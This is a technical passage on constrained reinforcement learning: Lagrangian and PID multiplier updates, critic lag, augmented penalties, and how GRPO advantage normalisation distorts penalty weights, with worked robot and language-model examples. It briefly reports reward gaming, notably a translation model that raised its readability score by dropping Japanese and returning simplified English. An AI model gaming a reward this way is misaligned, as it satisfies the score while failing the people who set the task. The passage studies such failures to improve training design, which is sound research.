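A mask works when the programmer can list the forbidden actions in advance. A limit on average cost provides no such list, and a fixed penalty enforces the limit only if the programmer finds the right weight. Lagrangian methods search for the weight during training. They replace the fixed weight with a multiplier λ and repeat three steps:

1. The program updates the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C.
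2. It runs the new policy and measures the average cost.
3. It adjusts the multiplier in proportion to the excess over the limit d, using a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

The multiplier λ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when the cost is below the limit and λ is zero. The objective therefore changes from round to round, but if training converges, the final penalty is the right one.

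Suppose a delivery robot makes contact with people 30 times per hundred trips, and the limit is 10. When the multiplier is 4 points per contact, the penalty equals the gain from careless driving, so the policy does not change. Each round of training removes 5 contacts per hundred trips for every point the multiplier is above 4, and adds 5 for every point it is below. The multiplier's step size is 0.1, so after each round it rises by 0.1 points for every contact over the limit, or falls by 0.1 for every contact under it.

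| Round | Multiplier during the policy update | Contacts afterwards | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

In round 3 the robot meets the limit, but the multiplier falls by only 0.5 and is still far above 4, so the robot becomes more cautious than the limit requires. The multiplier then keeps falling until it is below 4. The number of contacts rises again, to 15.6 by round 9.

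Old data make the delay worse. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports significant overshoot when multipliers were updated very often from a large store of experience. Much of that experience came from earlier policies, so the measured cost lagged behind the current policy's cost.

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier never stops growing. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent was given the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. Its multiplier kept rising, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept training stable. One way to normalise is to weight the reward by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost by λ/(1 + λ), so that a large multiplier doesn't enlarge the whole update.

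### Critics that lag behind the multiplier

A program can train a single critic on reward minus λ times cost, like the value function in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025). The critic's target then moves whenever the multiplier does, even if the policy stays the same. Let V_R(s) be the expected return from state s and V_C(s) the expected future cost. If the critic finished learning at a multiplier of λ_old and the multiplier is now λ_new, the critic's error is

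$$\big(V_R-\lambda_{\text{old}}V_C\big)-\big(V_R-\lambda_{\text{new}}V_C\big)=(\lambda_{\text{new}}-\lambda_{\text{old}})\,V_C(s).$$

After the multiplier rises, the critic overvalues every state that leads to future cost, and the error is largest where the expected future cost, V_C, is highest. If the multiplier rises by δ per round and the critic closes a fraction β of the gap to its target each round, the error settles at δV_C/β. With β = 0.1, the critic's estimates lag the multiplier by ten rounds.

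A critic that lags behind the multiplier can reverse the policy update. In the earlier example, the lobby has a return of 7 and 0.3 contacts, and the back corridor has a return of 5 and 0.01 contacts. At the current multiplier of 8, the lobby is worth 4.6 and the corridor 4.92. A critic that still reflects a multiplier of 5 values them at 5.5 and 4.95, so training shifts the policy towards the lobby. The gradient is biased because the program uses the critic to estimate the value of what follows each action. If the critic serves only as a baseline for returns computed at the current multiplier, its error adds noise but no bias.

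Separate critics for reward and cost avoid the problem, because neither target contains λ. The program computes a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C, then combines them at the current multiplier:

$$A=A_R-\lambda A_C .$$

This is exact because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The critics store (7, 0.3) for the lobby and (5, 0.01) for the corridor, so the program gets 4.6 and 4.92 as soon as the multiplier reaches 8. Stored experience must record reward and cost separately. Both critics must evaluate the current policy, but they can lag behind when it changes. A large multiplier also magnifies errors in the cost critic. An error of 0.1 contacts shifts the advantage by 0.8 points at λ = 8 and by 5 points at λ = 50.

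The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes separate critics as the usual design in safe reinforcement learning. *Why Dedicated Critics*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives what it calls the first theoretical analysis of this choice. Its theorem states that changing multipliers make a mixed critic's target drift, which biases the critic, and that dedicated critics for the reward and each constraint avoid this bias. The paper tests the designs on a simple example and on realistic power-system control with several constraints. In the power system, policies trained with dedicated critics satisfied the constraints, while those trained with a mixed critic did not.

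The formula δV_C/β suggests that the bias matters most when multipliers change quickly compared with the critic. Convergence proofs usually assume that this doesn't happen. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives the typical conditions, in which the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, and the ratios of slower to faster step sizes shrink to zero. Under those conditions, a mixed critic's lag would also disappear. Programs that keep the step sizes constant don't have this guarantee.

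In *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*, Huang, Yang and Wang (2026) used four critics to control batteries in a simulated electricity grid. One estimated the economic return, and the others estimated the size of voltage violations, their number, and the overloading of power lines. The method reduced the size of voltage violations by up to 80.5 per cent compared with the alternatives tested. It also included a new network for representing the grid, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the critics.

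### PID control

Control engineers would recognise the multiplier's oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update is integral control, which responds to the accumulated sum of past errors. They add terms for the current error and for its rate of change, which makes the multiplier a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

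$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Here ξ_k = J_C − d is the excess in round k, and I_k is the running sum of the excesses, kept at or above zero. The term ∂_k is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. If only K_I is nonzero, the formula is the plain update. The proportional term disappears as soon as cost returns to the limit, and the derivative term can raise the multiplier before cost reaches the limit.

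The next table applies the formula to the robot with K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0. It gives contacts per hundred trips.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_P = 0 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 19.7 |
| K_P = 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 10 |
| K_P = 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

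A proportional gain of 0.1 damps the oscillation, but a gain of 0.5 makes it permanent. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper on a widely used set of test tasks, similarly warns that too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate, too small a gain makes it slow, and too large a derivative gain makes it sensitive to noise.

The integral term can also grow too large when the limit is tight and early policies are unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running sum with a weighted average of past excesses. This prevents the build-up, but once cost settles at the limit, the average excess decays to zero and so does the multiplier. To sustain a multiplier of 4, the policy must exceed the limit by 4/(K_P + K_I), so a binding limit is never quite met.

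Evidence that PID control helps is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported that it performed better and was less sensitive to settings than the plain update. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after substantial tuning. In one of its driving tasks, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that only 1 per cent of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83.

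### Automatic updates against the best fixed weight

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared multipliers updated during training with the best fixed weights on four navigation tasks. With a cost limit of 25 and ten runs per setting, the plain update matched the best fixed weight on the circling and goal tasks and beat it on the button and box-pushing tasks.

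They attribute the gains to very different training paths. The multiplier started at 0.001, so the robot first learned with almost no penalty. That may have let it become competent before caution became worthwhile, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's language models benefited from a generous early reward. The study did not test the starting value separately.

A larger version of the study, which includes the sweep of fixed weights on eight tasks, started the multiplier at 1. On the four tasks with running robots, average costs were between 67 and 119 per cent of the limit with the plain and PID updates, and between 2 and 127 per cent with the selected fixed weights. The automatic updates therefore came closer to the limit, but they still exceeded it in four of 16 cases. No method was best on every task. The difference in return was largest for Ant at a limit of 25, where the fixed weight gave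 an average return of −2,602 and the automatic methods gave 3,387 and 3,332.

In the four-task study, plain updates often oscillated. PID control damped the oscillation, but Spoor and colleagues concluded that it needs careful tuning and is not consistently better. The larger version of the study tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term, so it provides little evidence about how much tuning matters. That setting had an integral gain of 0.0001, while the plain update had a step size of 0.035. Under the published formulas, the PID multiplier therefore accumulated past violations 350 times more slowly, which may account for some of the smoothing.

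### When only the average meets the limit

Oscillation can hide a violation in the training average. Since the plain update never lowers the multiplier by more than η times the shortfall, adding up T rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}J_{C,k}-d\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{\text{final}}-\lambda_{\text{initial}}}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the average cost over training cannot stay above the limit, although individual policies can still exceed it. In the robot example without a proportional term, the ten costs average 10.2, but the tenth policy has 19.7 contacts. With K_P = 0.5, costs from round 3 onwards average exactly 10, but no policy has a cost of 10.

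Wolf and colleagues also object to guarantees about averages, because caution in some rounds can offset violations in others. Averaging the networks' parameters does not help, because it does not necessarily average their behaviour. A programmer can instead save policies during training and pick one that performs well and meets the limit. The measured costs are noisy, however, so the chosen policy needs a new test before use.

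In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead handle the oscillation by adding the multiplier to the state, so the network learns how to act for every multiplier value in some range. After training, the network stays fixed, but the program continues to update the multiplier from the observed costs.

In the earlier two-route example, where the critical weight is 4, the trained policy takes the fast route when the multiplier is below 4 and the safe route when it is above. With a limit of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2, a fast trip raises the multiplier by 0.1 and a safe trip lowers it by 0.1. If the multiplier starts at 3.95, the robot alternates between the routes. Without choosing routes at random, it achieves an average cost of 0.5 and an average return of 8, the best that the limit permits.

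The limit then applies to the average over many trips, not to each trip. The robot also has to keep measuring contacts while it is in use. If its contact sensor fails and registers none, the multiplier falls and the robot drives less carefully.

### Correcting the policy before the multiplier catches up

The quadratic term in an augmented Lagrangian also reduces the delay. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a term that gives cost an effective weight of

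$$\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\sigma\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where σ is the strength of the quadratic term. This has the same form as proportional control. The difference is that the program re-estimates the cost several times while it updates the policy on one batch, so the penalty can weaken before the next batch arrives.

With a multiplier λ = 4, σ = 0.8 and a limit of 10 contacts, the effective weight is 0 at 5 contacts, 4 at 10 and 8 at 15, so the penalty starts before the robot exceeds the limit. Dai and colleagues show that, near the optimum, the remaining violation is roughly the error in λ divided by σ. If λ is 2 too low, the robot exceeds the limit by about 2.5 contacts at σ = 0.8 and about 0.5 at σ = 4. Their program increases σ when violations remain large.

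The method was compared with plain and PID multipliers on eight simulated tasks, and all three methods met the cost limit on average in every task. The table shows average returns on four of the tasks.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID control | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 998 | 1,039 | 1,063 |
| Car, circling | 1,240 | 1,205 | 1,263 |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 16.2 | 11.3 | 23.6 |
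| Point robot, pressing buttons | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The augmented version beat the plain multiplier on seven tasks and tied on the eighth. PID control did worse than the plain multiplier on five. Some of these differences are uncertain. For example, the 95 per cent interval for the button task is 8.6 ± 7.3. On the goal task, which had a cost limit of 25, the augmented version earned a higher return than the plain multiplier but was less certain to meet the limit. Its cost was 24.3 ± 19.7, compared with 22.2 ± 5.3 for the plain multiplier.

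A fixed σ can still overshoot where cost responds strongly to the policy's parameters, which is why CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, weakens the quadratic term there. If g is the estimated excess and ∇g is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, the shortest step that removes a fraction α of the excess is

$$\Delta\theta=-\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\,\nabla g .$$

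CSPO builds this step into the policy's objective, which gives cost an effective weight of λ + αg/‖∇g‖² when the policy exceeds the limit and λ otherwise. Suppose the excess g is 20 contacts and α is 0.5. The step has length 5 if the gradient has length 2, and length 0.5 if the gradient has length 20. If the gradient stays constant along the step, either step removes 10 contacts. An ordinary quadratic term would remove 100 times as many contacts with the larger gradient as with the smaller one.

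Dividing by a small, noisy gradient could produce very large corrections, so CSPO clips the factor and smooths it over time. Belouadah and colleagues measure how quickly a policy returns to the limit, how much reward it keeps while recovering, and how often it violates the limit during training. On navigation and locomotion tasks, they report that CSPO recovers faster and earns higher returns within the limit than other multiplier and penalty methods.

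Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed exact penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training. They prove that, with several limits, the penalty weight is large enough if it is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. As with a quadratic penalty, the program must still estimate the excess from samples.

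### Squared violations from noisy samples

The gradient of a quadratic penalty is 2[J_C − d]₊∇J_C, twice the excess times the gradient of the cost. If a program estimates both the excess and the gradient from the same trips, their product is biased. When a batch happens to contain unusually many contacts, both estimates tend to be too large, so multiplying them gives that batch too much influence.

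Suppose a robot takes a route with a cost of 1 on 60 per cent of its trips and a route with a cost of 0 on the rest, and the limit is 0.5. For a logistic policy without a baseline, the penalty gradient is on average 53 per cent too large with batches of ten trips and about 4 per cent too large with batches of 100. This error makes the robot too cautious, as the exact penalty also does.

Using separate trips for the excess and the gradient removes their correlation, but some bias remains because the program counts chance excesses but not chance shortfalls. With ten trips for each, the error is 24 per cent, hardly better than the 27 per cent from using a single batch of 20 for both.

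A plain multiplier avoids this bias if the program sets it before collecting the batch, because chance contacts in the batch then cannot affect the penalty weight. Adding a quadratic term computed from the current batch brings the bias back.

Wolf and colleagues designed their 2026 method to estimate the penalty gradient from a single batch. They first estimate the policy's occupancy measure (its share of time in each state and action). They then differentiate the penalised objective with respect to each share. The result is a number for every state and action, which they call a pseudo-reward, and any standard policy-gradient formula can use it. For a limit on ordinary cost with a penalty weight w, the penalty's part of the pseudo-reward is

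$$-2w\,\big[\hat J_C-d\big]_+\,c(s,a),$$

where Ĵ_C is the estimated cost. If w is 10 and the batch exceeds the limit by 0.1, each unit of cost loses the robot 2 points. The same construction works for goals that no fixed reward expresses, such as visiting many different situations. The pseudo-reward is then higher for situations that the policy rarely visits.

The pseudo-reward makes a single batch sufficient, but Wolf and colleagues still describe their gradient estimate as biased. Although their convergence proof accounts for the resulting error, a programmer using small batches should check whether doubling the batch size changes the final cost.

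## Advantage scaling in language-model training

A multiplier can enforce a limit only if raising the multiplier makes the policy violate the limit less. In language-model training, converting rewards into advantages can prevent this. When the reward includes a penalty, GRPO divides the penalty, along with the rest of the reward, by the group's standard deviation, which differs between groups.

### One violation among four failures

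Suppose a model attempts a task four times and fails every time. One attempt also breaks a rule, with a penalty of w. The rewards are −w, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is −w/4 and the standard deviation is 0.433w. The advantage of the attempt that broke the rule is

$$\frac{-w+w/4}{0.433\,w}=-1.73,$$

and each of the others has an advantage of +0.58. The weight cancels out, so a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as a penalty of 1,000.

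Without the violation, all four rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on the policy (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). The penalty is therefore the only learning signal in this example. Li and Shi point out that this is common when every attempt fails, and it can lead to the inaction trap they describe.

*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a general formula for the advantages in groups with only two reward levels. If a share p of the attempts has the higher reward, each of those attempts has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each of the rest has −√(p/(1 − p)). Neither value depends on the size of the gap between the two reward levels.

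### The effective weight of a penalty

Girgis and colleagues derive what happens to a penalty weight in general. Let S = R − wC be the combined reward, and let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the combined reward within a group. Z_R and Z_C are the reward and the cost after subtracting the group mean of each and dividing by its own standard deviation. The advantage is then

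$$A=\frac{S-\bar S}{\sigma_S}=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R-\frac{w\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C .$$

The effective weight of the penalty is wσ_C/σ_S. When all attempts fail, the task reward does not vary, so σ_S equals wσ_C and the effective weight is 1 for any w. Suppose instead that one attempt succeeds, for a reward of 1, and a different one breaks the rule. With w = 0.01, σ_S is about 0.434 and the effective weight is 0.01, so the same violation counts a hundred times as much when all attempts fail.

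Within a single group, dividing by σ_S scales reward and cost by the same factor, so one violation still offsets w points of reward. The distortion arises when training averages the updates from many groups, because groups with a small σ_S have too much influence.

Advantage scaling can reverse the direction of training. The novice described earlier succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, for a reward of 10, and breaks a rule in half of them. With a penalty of only 0.01, an attempt earns 0.495 on average and doing nothing earns 0, so the novice should attempt the task more often. If each group of eight episodes contains four attempts, about 81 per cent of groups contain no success, and in those groups only the penalty makes rewards differ. Averaged over all groups, the advantages of the four attempts add up to about −1.6. Training therefore makes attempts rarer even though the objective favours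 them, because the gradient is biased. Starting with a small penalty, which would otherwise protect a novice, does not help here.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measured how much the division can change the result of training, using a reward that included a bonus for diverse answers. With four attempts per group, the theory predicts that training without the division settles at a probability of 0.875 for one of the answers. With the division, the predicted probability is 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695.

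### Normalising reward and cost separately

The remedy in Constrained GRPO, the method of Girgis and colleagues, is to normalise each signal before applying the weights:

$$A=\lambda_R\,Z_R-\sum_k\lambda_k\,Z_{C_k}.$$

Each constraint k has its own multiplier λ_k, and these multipliers and the reward's weight λ_R always add up to 1. The next table shows how separate normalisation changes the advantage of the attempt that broke the rule, in groups of four. For simplicity, it keeps the reward's weight at 1.

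| Group | Combined, w = 0.01 | Combined, w = 0.5 | Separate, w = 0.01 | Separate, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, one breaks the rule | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.02 | −0.87 |
| One succeeds, another breaks the rule | −0.59 | −1.15 | −0.59 | −1.44 |
| One succeeds by breaking the rule | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.71 | +0.87 |

With combined rewards, a model that succeeds by breaking the rule gets the same advantage as one that succeeds without breaking it, as long as the penalty is below 1. Above 1, the rule-breaker's advantage drops abruptly to −1.73. With separate normalisation, its advantage falls gradually as the penalty's weight rises. In the novice example, separate normalisation with a weight of 0.01 gives the attempts a total advantage of about +0.27, so training moves in the right direction.

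Separate normalisation introduces a different bias by magnifying rare violations. If one attempt in sixteen breaks the rule, that attempt's normalised cost is √15, or about 3.87. If eight do, each violating attempt has a normalised cost of 1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective.

For a cost of 0 or 1 and very large groups, one can work out the new objective. If the model breaks the rule in a share q of its attempts at a task, the penalty's gradient is

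$$\frac{\nabla q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt q\,\big).$$

Training therefore minimises the sum of 2 arcsin √q over all tasks, rather than the sum of the violation rates q. Reducing a task's violation rate from 2 to 1 per cent counts about four times as much as reducing it from 51 to 50 per cent. The multiplier still responds to the true violation rate, so the limit still applies to that rate, but the permitted violations may fall on different tasks than they would under the original objective.

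### Lava, a battery and a budget of violations

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two versions in a simulated grid of 100 cells, a fifth of them lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal. Its battery lost 5 per cent of its charge per step, and it could stop to recharge. The limits allowed the agent to be on lava at most 1 per cent of the time and below 10 per cent charge at most 1 per cent of the time.

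With combined rewards, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers remained small. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and much noisier. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose towards the permitted limits, and the five runs differed less.

Testing a range of fixed weights isolates the effect from the multiplier updates. With combined rewards, a lava weight of 0.01, the smallest tested above zero, reduced lava visits almost to the minimum, with or without a battery penalty. With separate normalisation, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached its goal more often. In groups where all eight attempts reached the goal, or none did, lava visits are the main difference between attempts, which would explain why the smallest weight had such a strong effect.

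### Driving with an all-or-nothing score

The driving experiment used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path for the next four seconds. The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, checks whether the car is at fault in a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a traffic light. If the car fails any check, its score is zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. The benchmark's first stage uses real scenes, and the second uses synthetic ones in which the car starts from a bad position or heading.

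| Training method | First-stage score | Second-stage score | Stays in drivable area (first stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, benchmark score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, combined | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, separate | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| GRPO, multipliers, combined | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
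| GRPO, multipliers, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

Training on the benchmark's own score made that score worse. The objective was right, so the likely fault is a weak signal. A path that drifts over a kerb and a path that leads the wrong way into another car both score zero. When every path in a group breaks a rule, all of them score zero and the group produces no update. If 95 per cent of the paths in a difficult scene break a rule, this happens in 44 per cent of groups of sixteen. A model that reduces its violations from three to one still scores zero. PPO, which has a critic, also ended below the starting model with this reward, at 0.589 in the first stage.

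With separate costs, a path that avoids one violation but not another gets a better advantage than one that commits both. Girgis and colleagues set a target of 99 per cent for each of three checks and left out traffic lights, which the model almost always obeyed.

The results with fixed weights show that a stated weight can have little influence. The tuned weights put 80 per cent of the total on staying in the drivable area. Switching from equal weights to these raised compliance from 62.5 to 64.3 per cent when the rewards were combined, and from 66.1 to 76.5 per cent when they were normalised separately. Even so, no version with fixed weights beat the starting model.

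Multipliers account for most of the improvement in the first stage. Separate normalisation adds a smaller gain, from 0.743 to 0.774, but this is based on 450 observations, and the published scores include no measure of variation between runs. In the second stage, separate normalisation made a larger difference, but PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with multipliers, scored highest. It drove more cautiously, making less progress along the route and causing fewer collisions. It also required training a second model the same size as its critic.

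### When brevity is the reward

In the third experiment, models solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The main reward favoured short answers. The constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number, and the required rate of correct answers was between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on model size. Each cell gives the average number of tokens and the share of correct answers.

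| Model size | Multipliers, combined | Multipliers, separate | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 247, 64.0% | 293, 71.2% | 347, 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 335, 75.1% | 350, 80.2% | 753, 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 120, 73.1% | 257, 88.7% | 328, 89.1% |

With combined rewards, the largest model wrote answers less than half as long as with separate normalisation and got many more of them wrong. It was even less accurate than the 3-billion-parameter model. This is probably because a capable model often solves a problem on every attempt in a group. Only length then varies between attempts, so normalising the combined reward gives length full influence, however large the multiplier on correctness has become.

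Girgis and colleagues say that training met all the limits on the training problems and that the drop on test problems was small. The target for the largest model was 95 per cent, so a test result of 88.7 per cent fits that description much better than 73.1 per cent does. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate at this size, but it gave longer answers and needed a critic.

### GDPO and MO-GRPO

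Two earlier methods also normalise rewards separately, but neither sets limits. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) simply adds the normalised rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds them and normalises the sum again over the whole batch. The second normalisation keeps the size of the update stable when programmers add more rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues show that when several rewards are combined into one advantage, the most variable reward dominates it. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, respectively. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

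The MO-GRPO paper tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it returned a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model judged its translations better than the untrained model's 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

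Leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave only 42.6 per cent, so the division was not the main fault. The programmers had added two scores with different spreads, and the sum favoured readability even before the division. Normalising each score separately helped because it changed the objective, giving every reward equal influence. This is useful when the scales of the scores are arbitrary, but when they have a meaning, such as money or the number of people hit, it discards information that the programmer wanted to use.

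Liu and colleagues start from the detail lost when rewards are summed before normalisation. In a group of two, the better attempt has the same advantage whether it satisfies one more requirement than the other or two more. Their method normalises each reward separately, which makes the advantage twice as large in the second case. They also claim that it preserves differences that cancel in the total, as when three attempts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another. But these rewards are exact opposites once normalised, so with equal weights they still cancel.

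In a test on calling software tools, averaged over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent compared with GRPO, and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3 per cent accuracy on the smaller model but 0 per cent correct formatting, possibly because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies format differences in groups whose attempts are equally correct, so the distortion that inflates a penalty may also have helped the model learn the format.

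### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect. They argue that the smaller reductions did little because shortening an answer is much easier than solving the problem.

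Giving the model the length reward only when its answer was also correct, as in the last two rows of the table, worked better than changing the reward's weight. The figures are for AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
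| GRPO, length reward for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under the original rewards, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. The condition changes the objective so that brevity no longer compensates for an error. It also lets more answers exceed the length limit, which a developer with a strict budget might not accept. In Girgis and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO wrote answers of 127 tokens and got 76.8 per cent right. GDPO had no required rate of correct answers in that test, so the 12-point gap between it and Constrained GRPO reflects that requirement as well as the normalisation.

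Conditional rewards don't solve the problem of groups in which every answer is correct. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) considers the case where length penalties spread the rewards of correct answers evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer then has a normalised advantage of √3 for any α. In the experiments, normalisation quickly shortened responses and accuracy fell sharply, so the paper's method does not normalise. *APR* (2026) points out that *DAPO* avoids this case by training only on groups with both right and wrong answers. But this also discards the problems the model solves every time, where shorter answers probably carry the least risk.

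When every answer is wrong, a length penalty trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) therefore penalises length only in correct answers. If wrong answers are also penalised, the advantages in a group of two wrong answers stay the same size as their lengths converge, because the difference in reward and the standard deviation shrink together. The pressure towards shorter wrong answers therefore persists, but the paper is incorrect when it argues that the advantages grow without limit.

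When most answers in a group are correct, training can also discourage some of the correct ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group with 15 correct answers out of 16. If a correct answer earns 1 minus a length penalty and the penalties average 0.1, the group's mean reward is about 0.84. A correct answer with a penalty of 0.2 then has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. The paper suggests choosing a penalty weight that gives a correct answer of average length an advantage of at least zero.

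*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) objects that wrong answers, which earn 0, lower the length that correct answers are compared with when the group mean is subtracted. If half the answers are wrong and the correct ones average 1,000 tokens, each correct answer is in effect compared with a length of 500. This is less harmful than it sounds because the same mean is subtracted from every answer's reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, the advantages of two correct answers still differ only by the penalty on their difference in length.

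### Invalid actions and tool use

A large penalty can also obscure differences in task reward. *SLIC* (2026) trains small language models to design analogue circuits, with a constant penalty for invalid designs. Suppose three valid designs score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and an invalid one scores −1. Normalising all four scores together gives the valid designs advantages of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64, so the model learns little about which is best. *SLIC* instead normalises validity over the whole group and performance over the measured designs only, which gives the three designs performance advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

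*Act Wisely* (2026) describes the opposite problem in models that use tools to look things up or run programs. Developers give economical tool use a small weight so that rewarding it does not reduce accuracy. But when accuracy varies within a group, it accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the signal about tool use almost disappears. *Act Wisely* proposes optimising accuracy and tool use separately.

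Grading a penalty can also help, since it preserves differences that an all-or-nothing penalty removes. *ToolSciVer* (2026) compared a coarse penalty for tool failures with one that distinguishes malformed requests, failed executions, repeated errors and giving up after an error. The graded penalty gave smoother curves for reward, loss and gradient size, though smoother training is not necessarily better.

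There is little evidence for larger models. The largest model used to isolate the effect of the standard deviation is the 9-billion-parameter model in the experiment on diverse answers. Li and Shi trained larger models, but their main ablation kept separate normalisation throughout.

### Limiting the magnification

A program can also keep one combined reward and prevent the denominator from becoming tiny, for example by using the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendations rewarded by the share of people who chose an item. With group scaling, a single vote out of 40 can earn the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One 3-billion-parameter model diverged after about 850 steps. But a 2-billion-parameter model with an added control on length trained normally and did better with group scaling than with batch scaling, so the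 paper calls this magnification of small reward differences a worst case. *DLER* (2025) found that batch scaling alone reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Its full recipe, which also allowed larger policy updates and dropped groups without a balanced signal, recovered the lost accuracy.

Another way is to set a minimum for the denominator. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, did this for a hybrid vehicle that must finish a trip of 3,605 steps with its battery between 54.8 and 55.2 per cent full. Their method compares 48 simulated trips at each step t and divides by

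$$\max(\sigma_t,\varphi_t),\qquad \varphi_t=c\,\overline{|G_t|}+\nu,$$

where |G_t| with a bar is the average size of the remaining return, and c and ν are small constants. Normalising each step separately matters because returns vary much more at the start of a trip than at the end. A single standard deviation for all steps would shrink the signal in the last steps, where the battery limit applies.

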